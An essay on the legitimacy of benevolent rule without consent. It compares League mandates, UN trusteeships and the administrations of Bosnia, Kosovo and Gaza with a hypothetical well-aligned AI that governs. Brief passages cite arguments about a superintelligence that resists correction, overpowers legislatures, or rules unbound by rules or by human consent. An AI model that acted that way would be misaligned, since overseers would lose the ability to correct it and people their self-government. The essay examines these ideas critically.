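# Benevolent rule without consent: international administrations and the legitimacy of AI systems that govern

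## International administrations and the question about AI rule

An international administration is the government of a territory, in whole or in large part, by an international body or its appointee. The United Nations governed Kosovo and East Timor from 1999. In Bosnia, a foreign official called the High Representative has had the power to impose laws and dismiss politicians since 1997. In November 2025, the UN Security Council authorised another such body, the Board of Peace, to oversee the government of Gaza. The founders claimed that outside rule would benefit the people living under it, but those people rarely had a vote on it. Advanced artificial intelligence raises the same issue of whether a ruler that would govern well, in this case an AI, needs anyone's permission.

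The question is about governing power, the ability to make binding decisions for a population and have them enforced. An AI has this power if it sets tax rates that courts and police enforce, but not if it only advises a finance minister, however good its advice.

The question also supposes a well-aligned AI, meaning one that reliably aims at the good of the people its decisions affect. Nobody can yet build such a system and be sure of having done so, but the assumption helps separate two disputes that people tend to confuse, one about whether such an AI can be built and the other about whether it would have the right to rule. If good aims and competence are enough to give a ruler that right, only the engineering dispute remains. Otherwise, better safety engineering will not settle whether an AI may govern.

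An older name for this kind of rule is trusteeship, in which an outsider governs a population and claims to do so for its benefit until it can govern itself. The claim need not be true, so a government that strips a territory of its timber while claiming to develop it still counts as a trustee, even if a bad one.

### Two pairs of terms

"Legitimacy" has several meanings, and arguments about outside rule go wrong when they switch between them. A ruler has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does, and sociological legitimacy if the governed believe it has that right.

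A ruler can have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy, or the reverse. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents saw state policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate when they came in proper legal form, even though no independent courts or guaranteed rights backed the law. If the right to rule requires free elections, such a government has gained sociological legitimacy but still lacks normative legitimacy. Conversely, if half the country comes to believe a false story that a fairly elected government cheated, the government keeps its right to rule but loses much of its sociological legitimacy.

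The second pair, introduced by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, separates two grounds for a claim to rule. Input legitimacy rests on how a ruler makes decisions, including who voted, who had a hearing and who can object. Output legitimacy rests on how good the results are. An elected council that runs the water supply badly can still claim input legitimacy, while a foreign engineer who runs it well, but whom nobody in the town appointed, can claim output legitimacy.

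An AI that would govern well has about as strong an output claim as any ruler could have. Governing well takes competence as well as alignment, since a ruler may aim at people's good and be poor at achieving it. But the assumption that the AI would govern well doesn't establish who appointed it or who can overrule it, so it has no input claim until someone supplies one. The opening question therefore narrows to whether output alone can give a ruler normative legitimacy.

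### Alignment and legitimacy

Abiri's paper argues that alignment and legitimacy are separate. Alignment, on Abiri's account, concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely under evaluation. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to set and enforce those objectives, and whether the people living under the system accept that authority. Abiri argues that treating a well-aligned system as legitimate for that reason alone "mistakes performance for authorization", and that even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis.

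The main evidence is the history of social media. Platforms let far more people publish and organise, a large improvement by the usual measures of media access. But people still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech online, and the firms risked losing users and facing tighter regulation. Some responded by imitating courts. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that hears appeals and gives reasons for its decisions. Abiri grants that such procedures can make individual decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they justify how a firm moderates speech and leave open why it should have that power.

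This is suggestive, but users objected both that nobody had authorised these companies and that the companies' motives could not be trusted. Earlier work by Abiri and Guidi, which the paper quotes, describes platforms as "too concerned with profit to be believed to act in the public interest". A well-aligned AI would remove the grounds for the second objection. Since no large platform has been free of the profit motive, we cannot tell from their history whether the first objection would have caused a crisis by itself.

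Abiri also openly limits the paper's claim by using "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, as a matter of "recognition, not metaphysical correctness". The paper therefore supports only the prediction that people may refuse to accept a benevolent AI, leading to resistance and regulatory backlash. A defender of AI rule can accept this prediction and reply that those people would be mistaken, much as patients sometimes refuse a good treatment. Answering that reply requires an argument about the right to rule itself, and a record of rulers whose claim to good intent was at least more plausible than a technology company's.

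Abiri also uses "govern" in a broader sense than the one used here, writing that AI "already" governs because it ranks speech, filters job applicants and triages benefits claims. A benefits agency that acts on an automated triage exercises governing power, whereas a search ranking shapes what people know but no official enforces it. The historical trustees had a great deal of the kind of power the agency has.

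### From the sacred trust to the Board of Peace

The language of guardianship is older than any international organisation. Parker (2003), in *The Ultimate Intervention*, traces it to the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who compared the native peoples of the Americas to wards and insisted that a ward's property does not belong to the guardian. In the late eighteenth century, Edmund Burke called British power in India and North America a "trust". In 1831, Chief Justice Marshall of the US Supreme Court likened the Cherokee nation's relation to the United States to that of a ward to a guardian. The comparison limited what the guardian could take, but it also presupposed the guardian's own judgement that the ward could not manage alone.

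International bodies took up the idea after the First World War, when the victors had to decide what to do with Germany's colonies and large parts of the Ottoman Empire. Woodrow Wilson wanted the new League of Nations to take responsibility for them, but France, South Africa, Australia and New Zealand wanted to annex territory. Jan Smuts of South Africa and Robert Cecil of Britain worked out a compromise called the mandate, under which a state would govern a territory on the League's behalf.

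In Article 22 of its Covenant, the League of Nations applied the mandate system to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the modern world. It called their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and, in an explicit argument from competence, assigned their "tutelage" to "advanced nations" whose resources, experience or geographical position best fitted them for the task.

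The League graded its mandates into three classes. In the A mandates, some former Ottoman communities received provisional recognition as independent nations, subject to advice and assistance from a mandatory power. In the B mandates, mostly in Central Africa, the mandatory governed directly, under conditions such as a ban on the slave trade. The C mandates were South West Africa and several Pacific islands, which the mandatory could run under its own laws as "integral portions of its territory". Every mandatory had to send the League Council an annual report, which a permanent commission examined. Parker counts fourteen territories with some 20 million inhabitants when the system began in 1920: three A mandates, six B and five C. The drafters left self-determination out of Article 22. They made self-government depend on whether a people could stand alone, which Parker describes as a question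 of fact, whereas Wilson had earlier spoken of a principle.

After the Second World War the United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system that had a different goal. Article 76 of the Charter committed trustees to the inhabitants' development "towards self-government or independence", in line with their freely expressed wishes. The administering authority could be one state, several, or the UN itself. Article 78 barred the system from any territory that had become a UN member, because members are sovereign equals. Under Article 73, UN members that governed colonies outside the system accepted the well-being of the inhabitants "as a sacred trust", a phrase kept from the League. The Trusteeship Council helped to supervise the system, under which eleven territories reached independence or voluntary association with another state, the last of them Palau in 1994.

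Long before that, most of the world's governments had turned against the reasoning behind tutelage. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), usually known as Resolution 1514, called the subjection of peoples to alien domination a denial of fundamental human rights. It demanded immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of trust territories and colonies, without conditions, and rejected lack of preparedness as a pretext for delay.

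Outside rule returned in the 1990s under other names. In Eastern Slavonia, a region of Croatia then held by local Serb authorities, a UN administrator governed while Croatia regained control. *International Territorial Administration in the former Yugoslavia* (Stahn, 2001) describes the different route followed in Bosnia and Kosovo. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995 made Bosnia's High Representative the "final authority" on the meaning of its civilian provisions. In 1997, at a conference in Bonn, the Peace Implementation Council, a group of 55 governments and organisations, approved a much larger role. Under what are called the Bonn powers, the High Representative could impose interim laws when Bosnian institutions failed to agree, and could remove officials who broke the peace agreement. Within a few years, successive High Representatives had used these powers to settle the national flag,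 the currency's design and the common licence plate, as well as laws on property and the judiciary.

The UN's Special Representative in Kosovo had more power than the High Representative in Bosnia, who shared the work of government with elected institutions. In the mission's first regulation, the Special Representative took "all legislative and executive authority", including the administration of the courts. He could repeal existing laws, write new ones, and appoint or dismiss anyone in the civil administration, including judges.

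Lawyers disagree about whether these two arrangements belong together. In *Territorial Administration by the United Nations*, a report for the Institute of International Law, Sicilianos argues that they do because in both an international body exercises public authority, either in place of a state (Kosovo, East Timor) or within one (Bosnia). Sicilianos would keep both legally separate from the old trusteeship system because their purposes varied so much, including independence, autonomy and the reintegration of a region. That distinction matters less for the question of who may rule than for deciding which legal rules apply, because outsiders in all these places claimed to govern temporarily and for the population's good, which is trusteeship in the sense used here.

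| Territory | Dates | Legal basis | Who ruled | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League mandates (14 territories) | From 1920; most ended in the 1940s | Article 22 of the League Covenant | Britain and its Dominions, France, Belgium, Japan | Advice and assistance (A); direct government (B); government as part of the ruler's own territory (C) |
| UN trust territories (11) | 1947–1994 | UN Charter, Chapter XII | Individual states under UN supervision | Full administration on agreed terms |
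| Eastern Slavonia | 1996–1998 | Agreement of 1995 between Croatia and local Serbs; Security Council Resolution 1037 | UN Transitional Administrator | Executive power during the region's return to Croatia |
| Bosnia | Since 1995; Bonn powers since 1997 | Dayton agreement, Annex 10; Security Council endorsement | High Representative | Imposing laws, dismissing officials |
| Brčko (district in Bosnia) | 1997–2012, when supervision was suspended | Arbitration under Dayton, Annex 2 | International Supervisor | Binding orders within the district |
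| Kosovo | From 1999; independence declared in 2008 | Security Council Resolution 1244 | UN Special Representative | All legislative and executive authority, including the courts |
| East Timor | 1999–2002 | Security Council Resolution 1272 | UN Transitional Administrator | All legislative and executive authority, including justice |
| Gaza | Authorised from November 2025 to the end of 2027 | Security Council Resolution 2803 | Board of Peace, over a Palestinian committee | Oversight of civil administration, reconstruction and its funding; guidance of an armed force |

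Gaza is the newest case and in some ways the most unusual. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), passed by thirteen votes with Russia and China abstaining, approved the Board of Peace as a "transitional administration" until the Palestinian Authority had completed a reform programme and could take back control. A "technocratic, apolitical" committee of Palestinians would run daily services under the Board's supervision, and the annexed plan promised redevelopment "for the benefit of the people of Gaza". Southey's *The Security Council as Architect?* (2025) points out that the Board, unlike the missions in Kosovo and East Timor, is not a UN body, and that no earlier administration was chaired by the head of state of a permanent Security Council member. US President Donald Trump chairs the Board. Its *Gaza Executive Board* page lists fourteen members and identifies none of them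 as Palestinian. They include ministers from Turkey and the Gulf, an Egyptian intelligence chief, a venture capitalist and the former British prime minister Tony Blair.

So far the Board has more formal authority than governing power. On 30 November 2026 its High Representative for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, blamed both Hamas and Israel for delays and said the technocratic transition was still to come, according to Naharnet's *Trump meets 'Board of Peace' on Gaza plan* (2026). Four days later he said he expected the first international troops within 30 to 60 days, according to an interview in Arab News' *International force could enter Gaza in a month* (2026). Gaza is therefore good evidence of how governments justify trusteeship today, but it does not yet show much about how a trustee like the Board governs.

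The post of High Representative in Bosnia has survived several attempts to settle its future, and in July 2026, nearly 31 years after Dayton, foreign governments were still choosing who would hold the Bonn powers. Christian Schmidt announced his resignation from the post in May 2026, and the Council's Steering Board could not agree on a successor (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). His deputy, Louis Crishock, was to take over in an acting capacity on 1 July (Federalna, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*, 2026). In mid-July the Board's ambassadors still had not agreed on a candidate and left him in place (Federalna, *Ambasadori UO PIC-a*, 2026).

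### What the record can test

The trustees are the closest historical parallel to the ruler in the opening question. They came from outside the population, and they claimed to know better than local politicians how to run a country and to want the population's good. Anyone proposing that a well-aligned AI should govern would have to make the same two claims about the AI. The trustees also held real power, some for decades, so there is a record of the consequences.

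The comparison with AI rule is limited because these trustees were human and often self-interested. Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, was privately pleased with the C mandates, remarking that he had not won the freehold of New Guinea but had a 999-year lease. Smuts, who helped design the mandate system, thought the inhabitants of Germany's African and Pacific colonies were "barbarians" better suited to annexation. Parker argues for reviving the Trusteeship Council, yet concludes that in practice the B and C mandates looked very much like annexation.

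Even the founding texts combined the population's good with the interests of outsiders. Article 22 secured equal trading opportunities in the B mandates for other League members. Article 76 of the UN Charter put international peace first among the aims of trusteeship and added equal commercial treatment for UN members. Resolution 2803 ties Israel's withdrawal from Gaza to demilitarisation. Some of these aims may be reasonable, but a trustee who pursues them is not serving the population alone. A well-aligned AI, in the sense defined above, might also have to serve outsiders' interests, since its decisions would affect neighbours and trading partners.

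Stahn argues that the administrations in Bosnia and Kosovo differ from colonial rule because their officials act "in trust", in the interests of the territory, and under international authority. This is partly right, since no single state stood to acquire Kosovo as Australia had acquired New Guinea. But the mandatory powers also formally governed in trust, and that did little to restrain them. Bosnia and Kosovo are a fairer test of benevolent rule mainly because their rulers had less to gain.

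So a failure under trusteeship counts against AI rule mainly if better motives and better knowledge would not have prevented it. Suppose a mandatory power neglects schools because it wants cheap plantation labour. A well-aligned AI would not have that motive, so the case has little bearing on it. Now suppose an honest administrator imposes a sensible law that the local parliament was about to debate. Better motives would change nothing, and better knowledge would only make the law more sensible. If imposing the law was wrong, an AI could commit the same wrong.

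International administrations are in some respects easier to justify than AI rule. Most of the recent ones followed a war, in places where nobody agreed on who should govern or where existing institutions had broken down, whereas an AI might replace a parliament that works moderately well. The trustees also promised, at least formally, to leave.

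## The argument that a better ruler may rule

Defenders of benevolent rule, whether by a foreign administration or by an AI, usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The ruler knows better than the governed what is good for them.
2. The ruler reliably acts on that knowledge.
3. The governed do better under this ruler than they would under themselves.
4. Any ruler who meets these three conditions has the right to rule.

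If all four premises are true, a well-aligned AI that governs well has the right to rule without anyone's permission. The first three are factual claims about a particular ruler and population, and the fourth is a moral principle. Without the fourth, the others would show only that the ruler governs well.

The argument is most persuasive when mistakes can kill people. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), which goes on to reject the argument, Estlund recalls an ancient comparison with medicine: when a patient may die, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?" Elsewhere Estlund grants that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to do it. Refusing them that power would not spare anyone from coercion, because an elected majority also taxes and imprisons people who voted against it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Cato Unbound's *The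 Bossy Majority* (2006) that if giving orders because one knows better is arrogant, giving them without knowing better must be worse.

A well-aligned AI would also lack some of the failings that make people wary of human experts, such as taking bribes or giving jobs to relatives.

### Mill on good despots

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company, accepted a restricted form of the argument. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he held that Britain's settler colonies in America and Australia were ready for representative government but that India was not. If Britain held India at all, it had to govern the country itself, and such rule was "as legitimate as any other" if it did the most to help the people towards a higher stage of civilisation. Mill thought a good local despot was "a rare and transitory accident", whereas a civilised nation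 ought to be able to supply good despots constantly. An advocate of AI rule could make the same claim for software, because it does not die and leave power to a less able heir.

Mill compared this kind of government to "leading-strings", the straps that held up a small child learning to walk. In an earlier chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government*, he applied the comparison to peoples emerging from slavery, who in his view had learned to obey direct orders but not general laws. He thought their government should possess force but seldom use it, and should leave people to do much for themselves. His examples were the Incas of Peru and the Jesuits of Paraguay. Leading-strings were "only admissible as a means of gradually training the people to walk alone". Mill set a similar condition in a passage from *On Liberty*, reproduced in the blog post *John Stuart Mill on Benevolent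 Dictators*, which says that despotism over "barbarians" is legitimate if it aims at their improvement and achieves it.

So Mill agreed that results can give a ruler the right to rule, but the result he meant was a population that no longer needed the ruler. He had little evidence for his ranking of peoples, the lowest of whom he placed barely above animals. He also left the ruler to judge when the ruled were ready to govern themselves, and British rule in India continued for 86 years after his book came out.

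In *Post-Colonial Governments of Leading Strings*, Willner-Reid (2006) finds the same reasoning, without the insulting language, behind the UN missions in Kosovo and East Timor. Both missions took over a government to prepare people for self-government, and neither had an electoral mandate. Willner-Reid calls the result a "benevolent despotism", borrowing the phrase from Sergio Vieira de Mello, who ran the East Timor mission.

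Mill rejected even a perfect despot for peoples he considered ready for self-government. He wrote that to govern well, a despot would have to be all-seeing, with correct and detailed information about every branch of administration in every district. Such a despot resembles an AI more than any king. Mill granted this knowledge and "superhuman mental activity" for the sake of argument, then asked what would become of the subjects. He argued that people who cannot affect public decisions have little reason to think about them, and in time stop caring about their country. He therefore thought a good despot did more harm than a bad one in any fairly advanced country. He believed the mild rule of Augustus had left the Romans too passive to rebel against Tiberius.

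Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and elected councils but keeps the final say. Sooner or later public opinion will turn against one of the despot's policies. A despot who gives way becomes a constitutional monarch, and one who refuses must suppress the opposition or face a lasting conflict with the public.

These are claims about psychology and history, and Mill supported them with little more than broad contrasts, such as the one between the Greek cities and the Persian provinces. But if he was right about passivity, a ruler's better motives and knowledge would not help, since the more reliably a ruler makes good decisions, the less reason anyone else has to learn to make them. An AI could avoid the problem by leaving many decisions to the population, but it would then give up its power to govern those matters.

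### Knowing what is good for other people

The premise about knowledge conflates knowledge of means with knowledge of ends. An AI may well know better than any town council how to keep cholera out of the water. But whether the town should close its theatre to pay for new pipes is a question about ends. Informed and decent people disagree about such questions, and more data will not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

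In a debate with Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund doubts that even well-educated people have a general advantage on such questions. Most political decisions are also moral ones, and education may go along with other traits that narrow a person's moral vision. Caplan had controlled for race, class, gender and religion in his research on what educated voters know. Estlund replies that these are only the distorting factors we have learned to look for, and that we could reasonably suspect others. A sceptic could also suspect unknown distortions in an AI, since its developers chose what to train it on.

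Sometimes whether a decision is good also depends on who makes it. For example, a High Representative imposed Bosnia's flag. An AI might have predicted better than he did which design would cause the least anger, but people generally want to choose their national flag themselves, and an outsider can't do that for them, however much it knows.

Other failures of knowledge look easier to fix. Mill believed that the British Parliament of his day sincerely wanted to help working people, but that hardly any member ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". Almost all of them, he wrote, were sure that the employers were right about strikes. He thought foreign rulers found it even harder to understand the people they governed, because they depend on local people for information and tend to trust the most submissive. An AI that talked to every worker in the country might avoid both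 problems, so these examples count against human rulers more than against AI.

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, asks what happens when the ruler's knowledge is vastly greater. People cannot give examples of options that no person could think of, so Conitzer reverses the roles and imagines humans whom ants have somehow aligned with their interests. These humans try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In a series of mock memoirs, Conitzer varies what the humans are free to do:

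- Humans who perform only tasks the ants understand build bridges and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when one strikes they cannot stop colonies from collapsing.
- Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies breed anteaters on enormous farms, so as to have more to kill.
- Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where to find food, but have no way to explain infection.
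- Humans who may act only in ways the ants would recognise can steer sick ants away from the colony. They may not develop a drug against the fungus that is killing them.
- Humans who must protect the ants but never alter an ant hill fill other planets with laboratories for the purpose, while the ants stay on Earth.
- Humans who try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans do set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

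The memoirs show a difficulty with the claim that a ruler can know better than the governed what is good for them. The ruler has to either stay within what the governed understand, and leave much of its extra knowledge unused, or decide what they would want about things they have no concept of. Conitzer suggests that the Council might end up simply maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain, and that this would reflect the Council's idea of a good life for ants more than the ants' own.

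How much this matters depends partly on whether there are moral facts for an AI to discover. If there are, Conitzer writes, people may feel more comfortable entrusting themselves to it. But Conitzer also considers, in a footnote, that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with lizards. Acting on that discovery would be right but would not be good for the people the AI governed.

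The thought experiment assumes a gap between AI and people as wide as the one between people and ants. Conitzer accepts that with a smaller gap, where AI understands each subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime's study, people could still contribute usefully to decisions. We cannot learn from the history of trusteeship what effect a wider gap would have, because UN officials in Kosovo were no more intelligent than the people they governed.

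### Reliable action and a fair comparison

The second premise seems true by definition, since a well-aligned AI is one that aims reliably at people's good. But anyone who wants to put an AI in charge has to ensure that it stays well aligned, which depends partly on who can change it. Dickens's essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that whoever controls a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could defeat any army or legislature that stood in the way. If the AI obeys its controllers, it will behave well only as long as they do. Dickens considers an AI that would refuse orders to violate civil liberties, but points out that if it also resists correction, nobody can repair a mistake in its design.

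The results of foreign administrations are relevant to the third premise, but the premise first needs a fair comparison. Anyone who claims that people would do better under an AI than "under themselves" should say what tools those people would have if they governed themselves. A government that keeps its powers can still ask an AI for advice, and may get much of the benefit that way. The case for giving the AI power to govern then rests only on what people would lose by ignoring or misunderstanding good advice. Conitzer's ants lose a great deal because no one can explain infection to them. A finance ministry that can read a report, question it and run its own checks should lose less, though ministries do ignore good advice, sometimes for bad reasons.

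The comparison should also account for Mill's worry about passivity. A ruler may raise people's incomes and still leave them worse off if being able to run their own affairs is part of living well.

### Raz's test for authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory that comes closest to supporting the fourth premise. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", treats an authority as serving its subjects by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Under its core principle, the normal justification thesis, an authority normally has a claim on a person if that person would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating its directives as binding than by relying on their own judgement.

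Suppose Ana is building a house in an earthquake zone and wants it to stay up. Working alone, she would choose safe foundations six times out of ten. The official building code gives a safe design nine times out of ten. Ana is more likely to achieve her own aim by following the code, so the code passes the test for her on foundations.

She gets this benefit only if she follows the code even when she disagrees with it. If she overrides it whenever her calculations differ, she ends up with her own design every time and is back to six in ten. The directive therefore has to replace her calculations, not be one more point for her to weigh. Raz uses the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* illustrates the idea with a commissioner of American baseball who supports the Milwaukee Brewers and has to set that loyalty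 aside when doing the job.

On this account, authority varies by person and by subject. If Ana's neighbour is a structural engineer who gets foundations right 19 times out of 20, the code has no authority over the neighbour on grounds of expertise, though there may be other reasons for everyone to follow one standard. An AI could have authority over most people on drug doses but not on schooling, and this would not give it a general right to govern a population.

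Raz added the independence condition, which requires the subject to be one on which deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. An AI might choose a husband who would make Ana happier than the one she would choose herself, but most people would think it more important that she choose. Some public questions may be similar, such as whether a country should have an official religion.

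A defender of AI rule can object that Ana does not decide such questions for herself under democracy either, since she has one vote among millions. This is a fair objection, and the independence condition does fit marriage better than politics. But losing a vote still differs from having no vote. To protect self-government, the condition would have to be extended from what a person decides alone to what people decide together.

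Raz's account also requires that people be able to know that an authority meets these conditions. Placani (2021) doubts that this is feasible. It seems manageable for the building code, since Ana can find out how many houses built to the code fell down in the last earthquake. It is much harder for an AI whose policies take forty years to work. Assuming that the AI is well aligned implies that it would serve people well, but does not give them a way to tell it apart from a convincing imitation. By the first premise, the people who would have to check also know less than the AI.

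### Estlund's objection

Estlund disputes the fourth premise. He calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He defines authority as the moral power to require people to act by commanding them, and legitimacy as the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing commands because of the process that produced them. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens never consented to their government, and on Estlund's view expertise alone does not give it the right to rule them.

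The four-premise argument avoids the plain form of the fallacy because it states the missing principle openly. But Estlund also tests a similar principle, that whoever knows best what should be done may make and enforce laws. Under this principle, we would only need to find out whether Catholicism was true to know whether Catholics had the right to rule. If the Catholics were powerful enough, only they would need to decide. Estlund finds this implausible, and no more plausible for economists. The principle becomes more attractive if the ruler must also act reliably and leave people better off, but the doctor who operates on an unwilling adult may meet both conditions too.

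In Estlund's view, a person needs a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view to have authority over others. Some views do not qualify, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, so objections based on them carry no weight. But a view can qualify without being true. Even if the pope communicates directly with God, an atheist may reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine alone cannot justify coercing the atheist. Estlund conjectures that no way of dividing citizens into those who know and those who don't would be acceptable to all qualified points of view.

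In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best", when true, is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He adds that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agrees that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate.

Estlund justifies democracy partly by the quality of its decisions, not by numbers or fairness alone. A coin toss is also fair, but nobody wants to make laws that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. We respect a verdict partly because trials tend to convict only the guilty. Within limits, we respect it even when it is wrong, so a jailer may not free prisoners just because he believes they are innocent. In Estlund's view, democracy has similar authority because it does better than chance and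 is the most likely to reach good decisions among the procedures that all qualified views could accept. He allows that some less acceptable procedure might be more accurate.

This is a strong objection to AI rule, but it holds only while there is reasonable doubt about the AI's judgement. If an AI had set drug safety rules for twenty years with almost no errors, and outsiders had checked the results, doubting it on drug safety might stop being reasonable. Doubts about how it weighs liberty against safety would be harder to remove, because a track record can't prove an answer correct to people who disagree about what counts as correct. Caplan is right that everything then depends on which views count as qualified, and Estlund admits that settling this takes further work.

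### Whether old standards fit a new kind of ruler

Some philosophers doubt that principles about human rulers apply to machines. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks whether algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decision-making. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, reads Danaher as arguing that algorithmic rule is illegitimate because it is opaque, and finds this too simple. According to Volkov, opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of rulers' obligations to the public and of the public's rights, and algorithms do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant way. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algorithmic rule need new arguments.

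A minister who cuts a disability benefit and hides the reasons has broken a duty to explain. If an algorithm makes the same cut for reasons nobody can follow, it is less clear that the algorithm has broken a duty, because it may not be the kind of thing that has duties.

But somebody installed the algorithm, and that person has duties. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) likewise focuses on people, asking why those who control automated systems are entitled to make such decisions. It also criticises theorists who confuse legitimacy with accuracy, expertise or efficiency, as the four-premise argument perhaps does. Volkov's point is harder to answer when nobody controls the AI any longer. It is also awkward for defenders of AI rule in that case, because they want to credit the AI with a right to govern, and it would be odd for something to hold that right while owing nothing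 to the people it governs.

A commenter on Dickens's essay goes further and asks of a benevolent superintelligence, "why constrain its actions based on rules?" The commenter sees the rule of law mainly as a response to governments we cannot fully trust. In the commenter's view, fixed rules sometimes give bad results in cases where everyone would prefer an exception, and a benevolent superintelligence could make the exception. Anyone unsure whether an action would get them into trouble could ask it. It could even ban harmful speech without creating a slippery slope, since it would know where to stop.

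Dickens writes that we want a truly good form of government, which may turn out not to be democracy, but does not argue that a better ruler may rule.

If the AI's benevolence were common knowledge, the commenter would have a good case against many existing rules. Without that knowledge, rules are useful because residents can check whether officials follow them. A resident can check whether an official entered a house without a warrant, but to check whether the official did "what is best", the resident would have to know what was best, and the argument's first premise is that residents don't. The example also covers only exceptions that everyone would welcome, and leaves out those that people disagree about.

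The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that even an elected government should meet resistance from judges who block orders and civil servants who raise objections, because the resulting delays protect people from hasty or tyrannical decisions. This argument is weaker for a well-aligned AI than for a human government, since the AI might be neither hasty nor tyrannical. But the resistance would still help protect people if those who declared the AI well aligned were wrong.

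### Parents and children

Parents rule small children without their consent, for the children's own good, and almost nobody thinks this wrong. Parenthood is therefore the best everyday example of legitimate benevolent rule, and trustees have long used it. The League of Nations spoke of "tutelage", and Mill went straight from the care of children to societies in their "nonage", or legal minority. Some writers on AI now suggest that a superintelligence should treat humanity as a good parent treats a child. It would prevent disasters, leave room for small mistakes, and withdraw its help as people became more capable.

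Adults have better reasons than pride to reject the comparison with children. Parents have authority over a four-year-old because the child cannot yet manage alone, not because they are cleverer. If being cleverer were enough, a brilliant woman could take charge of her slower neighbour's money. Adults who can run their own lives can still do so even if somebody builds a machine that could run their lives better.

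A serious reply is that people's ability to manage depends on what they have to manage. A person who coped well with village life in 1800 might be helpless in a modern financial market. If AI systems made the world far more complicated, adults might no longer be competent enough to govern themselves. They would then have a strong reason to accept help with whatever had become too hard for them, but they could still judge many other things, including what they wanted the help for.

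Parental rule also has limits that the parents do not set. The law fixes the age at which it ends, and a court can take a child away from parents who abuse their position. Mill's despot had no such limits, and an AI would have them only if someone else imposed them.

Above all, most children grow up to be about as capable as their parents, but humanity may never catch up with an AI that keeps improving. If the AI's right to rule depended on its being more capable, that right might never lapse. Mill's own condition would count against such a ruler, since he accepted paternal rule only for people who would one day govern themselves.

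## What foreign administrations achieved

The third premise of the argument for benevolent rule is that people do better under the ruler than they would governing themselves. The history of foreign administrations is the best available evidence on this premise, but testing it requires defining "better". Administrators have usually promised peace, public services, working institutions and eventual self-rule, and they have often delivered only some of these.

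In Cambodia, a UN mission supervised the government in 1992 and 1993 and organised an election. Doyle (2007), in *The John W. Holmes Lecture*, lists the mission among the UN's successes, by standards he admits are "very modest": a peace that sustains itself, sovereignty, and some increase in political participation. A reporter for The American Prospect wrote in 1999 that the election went well, since most Cambodians voted despite threats of violence. But Hun Sen, who had held power before the mission arrived, still held it, and his government was still attacking its opponents. He did not give up the premiership until 2023, when his son took over. The mission succeeded in establishing peace, but it is much less clear that it established self-rule.

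Services can also improve when institutions do not. *External Actors, State-Building, and Service Provision in Areas of Limited Statehood* (Krasner and Risse, 2014) describes how an international vaccine alliance immunised about half of Sierra Leone's children during the country's civil war. It also reports that, outside the most fully functioning states, a state's capacity to make and enforce decisions has little to do with the services people receive. Good clinics under a foreign administrator are therefore not evidence that the country could run them after the administrator left.

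### Why counting failures misleads

*The Statebuilder's Dilemma*, a review published by IGCC, a University of California institute, quotes the political scientist David Lake as saying that statebuilding "fails more often than it succeeds". A high failure rate would not show that outsiders did any harm, because they mostly go to places where any government would struggle.

Suppose UN missions cut the chance of renewed war from 60 to 40 per cent in hard cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in easy ones. If the UN sends missions to 80 hard cases and 20 easy ones, about 33 of those 100 wars will restart. If another 100 wars get no missions, and 20 are hard cases and 80 are easy, about 20 will restart. Someone who compared only the two totals would wrongly conclude that missions make renewed war more likely.

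The bias can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is. As the magazine Inkstick points out, peacekeepers typically come because at least one of the warring parties, usually the government, invites them, and that party may invite them because it already expects violence to fall. Peacekeepers would then get credit for a decline that would have happened without them.

To measure what a mission achieved, we would need to know what would have happened in the country without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it from other countries.

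### The comparative studies

The best-known estimates come from Doyle and his colleague Nicholas Sambanis. Their first article, *International Peacebuilding* (2000), analysed 124 civil wars since 1945 and found that UN peace operations made a positive difference. They argue that the prospects for peace depend on how hostile the factions are, how much capacity the country has left, and how much outsiders commit. Outsiders can therefore make up for some of what a country lacks. According to Doyle, who by 2007 was using data on 129 wars, these three factors account for about 75 per cent of the successes and failures.

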